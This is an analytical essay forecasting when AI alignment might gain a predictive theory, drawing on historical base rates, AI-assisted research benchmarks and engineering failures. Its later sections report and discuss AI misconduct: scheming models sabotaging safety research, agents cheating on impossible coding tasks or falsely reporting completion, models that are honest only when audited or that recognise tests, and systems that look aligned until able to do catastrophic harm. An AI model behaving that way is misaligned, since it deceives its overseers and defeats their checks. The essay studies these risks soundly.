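Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. S(10) is 0.924, S(20) is 0.822 and S(30) is 0.734. A field that has gone ten years without a theory therefore has an 11 per cent chance of getting one in the next ten years (1 − 0.822 ÷ 0.924) and a 21 per cent chance in the next twenty (1 − 0.734 ÷ 0.924).

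### A rule for things that have never happened

Another approach needs no list of other fields. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is how often it has risen before. His rule of succession is:

chance that the next trial succeeds = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

Norton recounts that Laplace took history to be five thousand years old and offered odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day.

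If each year of alignment research is a trial, there have been ten trials and no successes, so the chance of success next year is 1 in 12. To cover ten years, multiply the chances of failure:

11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21

The chance of at least one success is therefore 10/21, or 48 per cent, more than four times the figure from counting.

The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and the other treats it as ten, and they get different forecasts from the same data. For alignment, one ten-year trial gives a 33 per cent chance of success in the next decade, and 120 monthly trials give almost 50. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that doesn't depend on the unit:

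chance of no success in the next t years, after T years without one = 1 ÷ (1 + t/T)

With t and T both ten, this gives 50 per cent, so the correction removes the inconsistency but leaves the forecast just as high. They warn that their rule, like Laplace's, works badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait, and both are true of alignment.

The forecast is high because Laplace's rule puts the chance of success at 50 per cent before the first trial. An explainer, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, points out that this would have given the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, an even chance of collapsing within a year. Applied to a new technology, the rule implies a 91 per cent chance of a predictive theory within ten years of first use, but only three of the thirteen past cases had one by then.

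Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50 per cent with a figure based on history. He was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and as cheaply. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in N, then after n failed years:

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

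The number v controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. Suppose the first-year chance is 1 in 100 and ten years pass without success. With v at 1, the estimate falls to 1 in 110. With v at 10 it falls only to 1 in 101, which would suit a forecaster who was already very sure how hard the problem was. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With v at 1, multiplying the yearly chances of failure as before gives a simple result:

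chance of success in the next t years = t ÷ (N + n + t − 1)

For a first-year chance of 1 per cent, this gives 10 ÷ 119, or 8 per cent, over ten years. Laplace's rule is the same formula with N = 2.

Davidson shows that when v is 1, the chance of success within the first N − 1 years is 50 per cent, so a forecaster can set N from the typical wait in past fields. The table's median of 90 years gives an N of 91, which means a chance of about 1 per cent in the first year. Davidson's list of eleven goals that scientists set and reached in their fields has a median of 75 years, though he measured from a different starting point. He also used a study of notable mathematical conjectures, which found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1-in-170 chance of being solved in any given year.

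His preferred figure for AGI was lower, about 1 in 300, partly because a list of successes leaves out the failures. The table of past cases also omits failures, so 1 in 300 is a fair pessimistic value for alignment. It gives a 3 per cent chance over ten years.

A forecaster can get the same numbers without defining trials, by choosing the median wait she thinks plausible. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, called the method useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" at inventing something would be. That complaint is reasonable, but it applies only to the explanation of the formula in terms of trials.

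### Why the answers differ

| Method, for a field ten years old | Next ten years | Next twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 10% | 10% |
| Lognormal curve | 11% | 21% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 100 | 8% | 16% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 300 | 3% | 6% |
| Laplace's rule | 48% | 65% |

Laplace's rule is the outlier because it uses no information about how long such things usually take. It starts at 50 per cent, and ten years of failure is too little evidence to correct that.

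The lognormal curve and the 1 per cent rule differ mainly in their medians, which are 70 and 99 years. If the rule's first-year chance is set at 1 in 71, to match the curve's median, it gives 11 and 20 per cent, almost exactly the curve's results. The forecast therefore depends much more on the median wait a forecaster assumes than on the choice of formula.

Counting past cases and fitting a smooth curve to them give similar forecasts over ten years but different ones over twenty. No finished case ended between its 20th and 50th years, so counting gives a zero chance of finishing in that period. The curve spans the gap between the quick cases and the slow ones, and it gives a ten-year-old field about a 10 per cent chance of finishing between years 20 and 30. With so few cases, the gap may be an accident, which is a reason to prefer the curve for the twenty-year forecast.

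Every method except counting may overestimate the chance of success over the next few years. Davidson tested a model in which a field has to complete several steps in order. The yearly chance of success in this model started far below the chance given by his simple rule, and took a few decades to come within a factor of two of it. Alignment is still in its first decade, and if its researchers have several steps left, they are unlikely to finish them all soon.

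### Changing the assumptions

The next table repeats the count and the lognormal fit with one assumption changed at a time.

| Change | Count, ten years | Curve, ten years | Curve, twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 10 (10%) | 11% | 21% |
| Alignment starts in 2022, so it is four years old | 2 of 12 (17%) | 10% | 20% |
| The wait ends at routine use | 2 of 12 (17%) | 7% | 15% |
| Cable and wing removed | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3% | 8% |
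| Chain reaction added as a one-year wait | 1 of 10 (10%) | 15% | 25% |
| Ciphers between strangers added as an unfinished case | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10% | 20% |
| Latest reasonable start for each past case | 2 of 9 (22%) | 20% | 37% |

Alignment's starting date makes little difference to the curve. The later start raises the count, because a four-year-old field could still develop as the cable or the wing did.

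If the wait ends at routine use, the count rises and the curve falls. The count rises because cable theory became routine 15 years after first use and wing theory after about 17, so both now fall within the ten-year period. The curve falls because every field took longer to reach routine use. (The fit leaves out the ciphers, since perfect secrecy never became routine.) There is so little data that the same assumption can raise one estimate and lower the other.

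Removing the cable and the wing lowers the curve's ten-year figure the most, to 3 per cent. Both ended before year ten and no longer describe a field of alignment's age, but they affect the fit's estimate of how widely durations vary. Without them, waits of 10 to 20 years look exceptional.

The chain reaction raises a different problem, because its theory came before first use and a lognormal curve can't include a negative wait. Entering the wait as one year raises the ten-year estimate from 11 to 15 per cent, but a forecaster shouldn't accept that increase, since we already know that alignment's theory didn't come first. It is more sensible to put such cases in a separate group. A field that has already waited a year for its theory can't belong to that group, so the estimate for alignment stays at 11 per cent.

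### Unfinished cases

Censored cases, such as the ciphers that strangers use, are unfinished, so it would be wrong to enter them in the fit as completed 31-year waits. Statisticians choose the curve that makes all the data most likely. A finished case contributes the curve's height at its duration to that likelihood, and an unfinished one contributes S(31), the chance of waiting longer than 31 years. With one unfinished case and eleven finished ones, this adjustment changes the fit only a little.

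General anaesthesia is a harsher test because of its 180-year wait, although that wait is for a sound explanation rather than usable prediction. Adding it as well lowers the ten-year figure only to 9 per cent.

Fields that will never get a predictive theory are harder to account for, because nobody can identify them in advance. About 40 per cent of the textbook teams Seymour Fox remembered never finished. Davidson assigned a 10 to 20 per cent probability to AGI being impossible. If one field in five never gets a predictive theory and the rest follow the lognormal curve, a ten-year-old field has a 9 per cent chance of getting one in the next ten years and a 16 per cent chance in the next twenty.

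The starting dates of the past cases matter more than any of this. If four of the cases start later, the curve's median falls from 70 years to 36, and the ten-year chance nearly doubles to 20 per cent. The later starts are Watt's engine for steam, welded ships for cracks, the wireless traffic of 1914 for shared-key ciphers, and the turret ships of the 1860s for ship stability. Some of these leave out years in which people were already learning. But the higher chances are the better estimates for a reader who thinks the early starts include years when nobody was trying.

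### A range and not a point

One success in ten cases is very weak evidence about the true rate. If the cases were independent draws, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate would run from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

The cases are also not independent. Steam engines and boilers shared engineers, and brewing and canning relied on much of the same microbiology. The ten cases that lasted beyond ten years come from only six families: ships, steam, metals, food and drink, reactors and ciphers. One of the six families, or 17 per cent, had a case that ended between years 10 and 20.

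The finished cases also fall into two clusters, with four waits of 19 years or less and eight of more than 50, so averaging them can mislead. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-five chance that alignment resembles accident prediction in nuclear plants and will have its theory by year 20. Otherwise, she thinks, it resembles the slow fields, all of which took at least 52 years. Her forecast is 20 per cent by 2037 and stays there until the late 2060s. Such a forecast depends almost entirely on which cluster alignment belongs to, and we can't determine that from the durations.

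The calculations other than Laplace's rule give probabilities of about 3 to 25 per cent for the ten years to 2037 and about 6 to 37 per cent for the twenty years to 2047. A forecaster who needs a single number could use 10 per cent for the shorter period and something under 20 per cent for the longer, but these are rough figures and the second digit isn't meaningful.

Davidson's original use of his method is a reason not to trust even the range too much. In 2021 his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18. He said clearly that the method ignored evidence about how close AI was to AGI and how fast it was improving. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives an even chance of AGI by 2034. His definition is looser, requiring only AI that could do 90 per cent of desk-based jobs, but that can't account for most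 of the difference. A forecast from past durations is a starting point, and strong evidence about the field itself should be able to change it substantially.

### What others have forecast

Most published forecasts are about different events, so they allow only a loose comparison. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. That month Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, opened a question on whether the company would announce success by the deadline. In June 2026 the question's 218 forecasters put the chance at 1 per cent.

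That is close to the historical rate, since the lognormal curve and the 1 per cent rule both give a ten-year-old field a chance of about 1 per cent a year. The agreement is partly luck, because the Metaculus question is about an announcement by one company. OpenAI could announce success too early, and another laboratory could find the answer first.

Another Metaculus question asks what share of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider the techniques of the time sufficient. In 2025 the median forecast was 31 per cent, with half of the probability between 16 and 52. By June 2026 the estimate had fallen to 20 per cent. These figures look more hopeful than the historical ones, but experts could call techniques sufficient without being able to predict anything from theory, as boiler inspectors in 1860 might well have done with the pressure test.

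Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, noted in a 2023 *Time* article (quoted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All*) that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities. He wrote that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long, which points to 2053 or later. He reasoned from a single case, but the larger table broadly supports his estimate, since the lognormal curve gives only about a 25 per cent chance of a predictive theory before 2053.

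Researchers' opinions about their own progress vary widely. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) found that the roughly 125 alignment researchers who answered generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some alignment researchers have become more relaxed since then. One of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in effect that the field is still working "on easy mode", since current models aren't really superhuman yet. Garriga-Alonso expects developers to learn from repeated failures, which is how craft improves, so his confidence is compatible with a low forecast for theory.

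The historical figures support the doubts in the 2024 survey. If AGI arrives in 2034, the year to which Alexander gives even odds, the chance that alignment will have a predictive theory by then is about 6 to 8 per cent. Alexander is more optimistic about safety. In the future he considers most likely, AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers arrive in the early 2030s. They build reliable detectors of deception without fully explaining how the models work, and their superintelligent successors complete the alignment work, probably around the end of that decade. The lognormal curve gives about a 13 per cent chance of a usable theory by 2039, but it is based on fields in which people did all the research.

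## What could make alignment faster or slower than past fields

The historical curve gives alignment about a 10 per cent chance of having a predictive theory by 2037 and under 20 per cent by 2047. These figures need adjusting for the ways alignment differs from the fields behind the curve. The biggest difference is probably that AI systems can do research, whereas people did all the work in those fields. Other differences matter too, and some suggest a longer wait.

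| Trait | Past fields that had it | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap tests | Cables, wings, reactors, steam engines, brewing | Yes, for situations that researchers can stage |
| An agreed measure | The same five | For training loss, but not for misconduct |
| Theory ready to borrow | Cables, wings, reactors | Some, from statistics and physics |
| A subject that stays the same | Most, though new steels outdated the Charpy rule | No |
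| A subject that can't respond to a test | All except ciphers | No |
| Researchers who are not people | None | Yes |

### An unusually open machine

Neural networks are easier to observe and experiment on than steel or boilers were. Simon and colleagues point out that a researcher can record every weight (an adjustable number in the network), every activation (a number the network computes while handling an input) and every change that training makes. The researcher can also repeat the training with one thing changed, as often as the budget allows. By contrast, Sorby needed a better lamp to see the layers in steel, and the Franklin Institute had to blow up a boiler in a quarry. Simon and colleagues think the real obstacle is complexity, since billions of visible numbers interact in ways that nobody can follow.

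Judging by history, cheap tests are a smaller advantage than one might expect, since steam engineers and brewers also had them and still waited roughly a century or more for a predictive theory. Theories of the cable and the wing came within ten years. If we count from 2017, alignment would need a theory by 2027 to match them, which it can hardly do. A forecaster who counts from 2022 can be more hopeful, since the ten years then end in 2032. Openness probably adds a point or two to the ten-year figure.

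Having theory to borrow from another field separated the quick fields from the slow ones much better, but one theory borrowed for AI has already disappointed. Theorists first used statistics to work out how well a learning system would do on new data. According to Simon and colleagues, this gave neat guarantees for simple systems, but neural networks did much better than the guarantees could explain. Learning mechanics borrows from physics instead. Physics may be the right choice, but Combrune was mistakenly confident about the chemistry he borrowed, so this is no reason yet to change the forecast.

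### AI systems that do research

OpenAI has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The intern is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

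*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. It used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip, with a limit of 40 hours. The second model also wrote and ran the code for 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and the best human attempt at each problem became the standard.

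compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed ÷ chip time the model needed for the same score

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a speed multiplier of 2.3, so it needed about 17 hours to get as far as the expert got in 40. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between problems. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An Opus 5.5 run cost about $280, and an expert's run cost about $9,100.

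Models now find a good answer much sooner, but the quality of their final results has risen more slowly. The score they reach by the end of a run, relative to the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. This slower rate is probably the better guide for a field that doesn't have its answer yet.

Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions to look for new ideas, and found that every component already existed in the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the lack of new ideas may be due more to the problems and the time limit than to the models.

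Mathematics provides a more dramatic example of AI speeding up work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents rewrote the theorem's proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years, but the agents did it in 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. They succeeded after moving to a platform that showed which statements still needed a proof.

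Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports the formalization of a larger proof, the classification of finite simple groups. Some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which formalized it in Lean in 24 days. They found 34 notable problems in the published record, along with many small errors.

Anthropic then repeated the Fermat job with 1,000 agents and no researcher steering them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they finished in 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the original time. The agents also ran on a newer model and started with 47 results the first team had proved, so the run isn't a clean test of what extra agents achieve.

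In both cases the agents were translating and repairing known mathematics. AI has also produced new mathematics, and Anthropic cites recent work on the Riemann hypothesis as an example. But mistakes in all this work are fairly easy to find, and Lean detects them immediately. A team can still make progress with a thousand bad ideas for every good one if a computer rejects the bad ones.

### When nobody can check the answer

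Alignment has no equivalent of Lean. To see how much a clear score helps, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of their problems. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, either drop could be chance, and the experts the models were compared with had seen the scores. If the models do lose about half their speed, the loss is bearable, because a field whose speed keeps doubling would regain it in one doubling time.

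Choosing which questions to study seems harder for AI than choosing experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the estimated agreement among humans was 77 per cent.

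Training may close some of that gap. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that eleven leading models barely beat chance at judging research pitches in management, but models did much better after further training on journals' decisions. Alignment is a young field with few such decisions to learn from, and it isn't clear that its journals and conferences have chosen well. In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors wrote that nobody knows how far improvement on one hard-to-check test carries over to others.

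Using more AI agents doesn't seem to make up for a lack of judgment about which experiments to run. *rTaste* (2026) found that a team of agents proposed experiments that were, on average, not measurably better than those of a single agent running the same model. It also cites a METR risk assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set its research agenda.

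AI could also help in a way no past field experienced, by predicting results without a theory. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best accuracy that random noise allows, and on the current trend they would close 90 per cent of it by about October 2030. A model that forecast misconduct this well would be as useful to developers as the Stanford propeller tables were to aeroplane designers. Like the tables, though, it would depend on conditions that somebody had already measured.

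### Letting AI align AI

Some alignment researchers want AI to take over most of their work. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes the goal as an AI that safely does every intellectual task in the field at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could do that work. Such a system could work much faster than people, and developers could run as many copies as they could afford.

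Carlsmith, a philosopher, thinks the plan depends on how people check the work. In some research the goal is to raise a number, and everyone can see whether it has risen. Other research is ordinary science, like AISI's replays of its July accident, and people have a good record of judging that. But parts of alignment are closer to philosophy, where people can only think hard about an argument and often never agree. He hopes automated researchers will first do much of the experimental work, then use it to find better ways of checking the rest.

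One objection is that these AI researchers would themselves be unverified. A scheming AI, meaning one that pursues a hidden goal, could sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that the plan could fail even if no AI schemes. In the version they consider, each generation of agents helps gather evidence about whether the next one is safe, and developers release the next one if the evidence looks good.

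They argue that training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so it tends to remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents with the same weights and training data are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 per cent. Leveson made the same objection to majority voting among computer programs.

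Errors could also build up over time. If each safety assessment has a 95 per cent chance of being right and nobody catches the wrong ones later, the chance that ten in a row are right is 60 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that agents are unreliable when a task is too hard for them. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of samples.

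This is a strong argument against accepting an AI's judgment that its successor is safe. It is a weaker argument against letting AI work on a predictive theory, because the theory has to forecast rates of misconduct that other people then measure. If the theory contains a mistake that every reviewer missed, the measured rates should eventually differ from the forecasts.

Counting failures works for an assistant that misleads one accountant in a hundred thousand, but not for an AI that would behave well until it had a chance to do catastrophic harm, because nobody can safely give it that chance to see what it does. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". AI researchers are therefore a good reason to raise the forecast for a theory of ordinary misconduct, but a much weaker reason to raise it for a theory of the worst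 cases.

### A subject that keeps changing

Researchers who study AI models can't be sure that their findings will apply to later models, and new models arrive quickly. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind most of AISI's July incidents, had a successor by November. Pasteur, by contrast, could publish a book on beer in 1876 and expect yeast to behave the same way ten years later.

Some findings outlast the models they came from, as the scaling law for training loss has. But suppose a fifth of what researchers know about how models behave goes out of date each year, while they add one year's worth of new knowledge. Their knowledge can't grow beyond five years' worth unless they learn faster, because at that point they lose as much each year as they gain.

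The AI skills that speed up alignment research also speed up AI development, so faster research is less reassuring if it also has to finish sooner. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a tool for forecasting AI progress, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive extrapolation.

The model being tested may also notice the test, as recent Claude models often do. This removes much of the benefit of cheap experiments, because researchers may learn little more from a million runs of a test the model recognizes than from a few. They also have no agreed unit for recording the results. Nobody has yet defined a unit of honesty, for example, that would let two AI companies compare their measurements. Electrical engineers once had a similar problem, and after the first Atlantic cable failed,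 a British inquiry asked for standard units of electricity so that they could compare theirs.

Ciphers are the closest past match on both counts, and both cipher cases took more than thirty years. Counting each case twice lowers the chance of success in the next ten years from 1 in 10 to 1 in 12. The change is small, but a forecaster who makes it can't also claim the full benefit of cheap tests.

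### Steps that have to come in order

A company that hires ten times as many researchers may not get its answer ten times sooner. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives an economic reason. Two teams can make the same discovery, so doubling the number of teams may not double the number of discoveries in the way that doubling the number of factories can double the output of goods.

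Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment research group, thinks alignment is severely limited by work that adding people cannot speed up. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those years in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 are four 25-year pieces that can run at the same time, but adding people doesn't shorten any of them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that completed all 900 of the parallel years but brought AGI two years closer would be disastrous, because it would leave only 24 years for work that takes 25.

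The 25-year figure is an illustration, not a measurement. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* quotes Soares's real examples, which are Albert Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Einstein needed about eight years, from 1907 to 1915.

A larger field can pursue more lines of research at once. If a few lines turn out far better than the rest, trying ten times as many makes it much more likely that somebody is working on a good one. However, each line still needs a minimum amount of time.

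Work that has to be done in a fixed order can still go faster. Later results in the long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depend on earlier ones, yet 1,000 agents worked through it in little more than a day. Jaffe and Sherburn allowed only one experiment at a time, so their multiplier also measures the speed of sequential work. If one of Soares's 25-year pieces of work is mostly thinking, an AI that thinks ten times as fast might finish it in two and a half years.

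Thinking faster doesn't shorten steps that have to happen in real time. Checking a forecast about how a model behaves in three-month jobs takes three months. If the forecast is wrong and the researchers need three more tries, the process takes a year, and by then customers may have moved to a newer model.

### The effort clock

Calendar years are a poor measure of how much work a past field needed. Sorby's study of steel, for example, lay almost idle for twenty years. An effort clock instead measures progress in units of research work, where one unit is the progress a typical past field made in one calendar year, including idle periods.

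Suppose alignment has 100 of these units left. This is a cautious figure, since the lognormal curve gives a ten-year-old field a median of about 70 more years. Suppose also that research now moves at the speed of past fields, and that this speed doubles every d years. Then:

work done in T years = (d ÷ 0.693) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

If the speed doubles every two years, researchers complete about 3 units in the first two years, 20 in the first six and 89 in the first ten. They finish after 10.3 years and do about half of the work in the last two. Because they are working so fast by then, doubling the total from 100 units to 200 would add only two more years.

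Now suppose a fifth of the work, 20 units, can't go any faster than it did in the past. The other 80 units take 9.7 years. The whole job takes 20 years if researchers can do the slow part alongside the rest from the start, and about 30 if they can begin the slow part only after everything else is done.

| Research speed doubles every | Years needed if all the work speeds up | Years needed if a fifth does not |
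|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 20 to 22 |
| 1 year | 6 | 20 to 26 |
| 2 years | 10 | 20 to 30 |
| 5 years | 19 | 20 to 38 |

The three-month row matches the growth in TasteVal's compute multiplier, and the one-year row is close to the growth in its final scores. But TasteVal's problems can be scored quickly and clearly, so two years is a reasonable guess for alignment, though it might still be too fast. A shortage of chips could also stop the growth. If research speed levelled off at ten times its past rate, the 100 units would take 14 years even with no slow part.

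Outdated knowledge is a smaller problem when research is accelerating. If a fifth of what researchers know becomes outdated every year but research speed doubles every two years, the work takes little more than a year longer than it would if no knowledge became outdated.

The share of work that can't speed up has the largest effect on how long alignment would take to reach a predictive theory. If the rest of the work doubles in speed every two years, raising that share from zero to a fifth doubles or triples the wait. With the share at a fifth, the wait is at least 20 years even if the rest doubles in speed every three months.

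The table adjusts the forecast with the same method, using the lognormal curve but counting units of work instead of calendar years. In the last row, a fifth of the remaining work can't speed up, and each range depends on when that work can start.

| Assumption about research speed | Chance by 2037 | Chance by 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at the past rate | 11% | 21% |
| It doubles every five years | 22% | 62% |
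| It doubles every two years | 57% | over 99% |
| It doubles every two years, except for a fifth of the work | 22 to 41% | 45 to 60% |

The figure of over 99 per cent is not credible, because it depends on research being about a thousand times faster by 2047 and on every field eventually getting a theory.

A forecaster who is unsure whether AI will speed up alignment research could give equal weight to the first and last rows. If she also assumes that one field in five never gets a predictive theory, the chance that alignment gets one is between 13 and 21 per cent by 2037, and between 26 and 32 per cent by 2047. Alignment's changing subject and lack of an agreed measure favour the lower end of these ranges, perhaps 15 per cent by 2037 and a little over 25 per cent by 2047. These estimates are noticeably higher than the historical figures, but they depend on the equal weights, which are a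 judgment, and other weights could be defended.

Better data could replace some of that judgment. OpenAI's figures, which Help Net Security reproduces, show every category of its research activity rising since the start of the year, but a company can do more research without understanding its models any better. It would be more useful to record, for each alignment project, when a team asked the question, when it had an answer, and when an independent count confirmed or refuted that answer. Suppose a typical project used to take six months to reach an answer and another twelve to confirm it. If agents cut the six months to a week but confirmation still took twelve months, the field could move at most one and a half times as fast as before, however fast the agents became.

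## Whether safety has to wait for theory

A 15 per cent chance of a predictive theory by 2037 is alarming only if developers can't make AI safe without one. The history of steamboats suggests they might be able to, since boiler explosions fell after 1852 even though at least one federal inspector still believed a mistaken explanation of why boilers burst. Many people expect AI safety to improve in a similar way. Others think very powerful AI is an exception, because its first serious failure could leave nobody alive to learn from it.

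### The case for practice

LeCun answered the charge of alchemy by saying that engineers have almost always built first and explained later. In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) points out that Watt didn't wait for thermodynamics and that people farmed for ten thousand years before molecular biology, but suspects that for language models the explanation may never come. Cheng argues that a full explanation of a language model would be a set of human-readable rules. Programmers in the 1980s built AI from such rules, and language models do far more than those programs could, so Cheng concludes that the models' most valuable abilities can't be explained that way.

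Even if that is right, it doesn't rule out a predictive theory, because such a theory doesn't have to list every rule a system follows. The scaling law, for example, predicts a model's loss without describing anything the model has learned.

People who trust practice usually admit that it will lead to some failures. Othmar Ammann, a bridge designer who helped investigate the Tacoma Narrows collapse, wrote that engineers entering new territory have to rely on judgment, and that if failures follow, "we must accept them as a price for human progress" (reprinted in STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*). Utne Reader's *“Good Enough” Bridges Aren’t Good Enough* argues that one major bridge failure every thirty years does not discredit engineers' understanding. Garriga-Alonso, the researcher who left his safety job, likewise expects AI developers to learn from repeated failures.

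Cheng, by contrast, expects alignment to become less reliable as models get stronger. A sufficiently intelligent model could learn to look aligned without being aligned.

### The case for theory

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing can't settle how a model will behave in new conditions. Two networks can do equally well on the same training data while computing their answers in different ways. Suppose one accounting assistant reports losses honestly, and another does so only when an auditor is likely to look. If an audit was likely in every training example, both would get the same score.

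Training may even favour the wrong one. Honest behaviour in every situation can be complicated to represent, and a shortcut that usually gives the same result can be simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use a result from statistics, in which n is the number of training examples. The simpler solution wins as long as:

n ÷ ln n < complexity saved ÷ extra loss per example

If the shortcut is 50 units less complex and adds 0.01 to the loss, the right-hand side is 5,000, and the shortcut wins until there are roughly 55,000 examples. The result applies to an idealised form of learning, not to the way developers train networks. In one experiment, ordinary training did reach a simple solution before a complex one, but the simple solution worked better on new cases.

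They call the opposing view "empiricism is enough". They concede that machine learning has reached its present abilities with almost no theory of this kind, but reply that theory becomes critical when people push a technology far outside its normal conditions. Their main example is steam power. As pressures and temperatures rose, people died, governments investigated, and engineers came to need thermodynamics for safety.

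Steam is a weak example, because engineers mostly used thermodynamics to work out how much coal an engine should burn. Inspection, better pumps and knowledge of the strength of iron did more to prevent explosions. The nuclear reactor is a much better example, because engineers could not sensibly have found the limits of a chain reaction by exceeding them.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can safely test their methods only on AI that is too weak to overpower humanity. In their view, the methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so, because a failure would kill the people who might have corrected it. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

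Trial and error depends heavily on later attempts. Suppose a new design has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and engineers halve that chance each time they study a failure. After five failures the chance is about 1.6 per cent, but builders who get only one attempt face the original 50 per cent.

A theory doesn't guarantee success on the first attempt either, as the xenon problem at Hanford showed. But Fermi's team could approach a self-sustaining reaction cautiously because they could calculate how close each pile was to one. AI developers have no comparable number to watch as their models become more capable.

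### Four bridges

The history of bridges shows both the value and the limits of theory for safety. By the 1840s engineers could calculate the forces in an ordinary beam, but large bridges kept falling for more than a century afterward.

| Bridge | Deaths | What failed | What the designer had stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England, 1847 | 5 | A cast-iron girder buckled sideways | Girders of this type, to about 95 feet |
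| Tay, Scotland, 1879 | 59 known, perhaps 75 | Cross-bracing gave way in a gale | Spans planned at 200 feet, to as much as 245 |
| Quebec, Canada, 1907 | 75 | Steel members buckled under compression | A main span planned at 1,600 feet, to 1,800 |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States, 1940 | 0 | The deck twisted until it broke | A deck so narrow that the span was 72 times its width |

Foundries in the 1840s rarely cast beams longer than about 30 feet. Robert Stephenson joined castings end to end to cross the Dee, and added wrought-iron ties as a precaution. According to UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases*, the ties pulled off-centre and squeezed the top edge of the girder, which most likely made the girder buckle. In May 1847 workers spread five inches of stone over the deck, partly to protect it from sparks, and the bridge collapsed under the next train.

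The government inspector had disliked this type of girder. The engineer Henry Petroski recounts in American Scientist (2004) that the inspector more or less admitted he had passed the bridge because so many others like it were standing. That was weak evidence that the design was safe. If 20 similar bridges are standing, we can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 14 per cent of such bridges fail, and this applies to the next bridge only if it really is similar. Stephenson couldn't have calculated the sideways buckling, because the theory of it dates from 1899.

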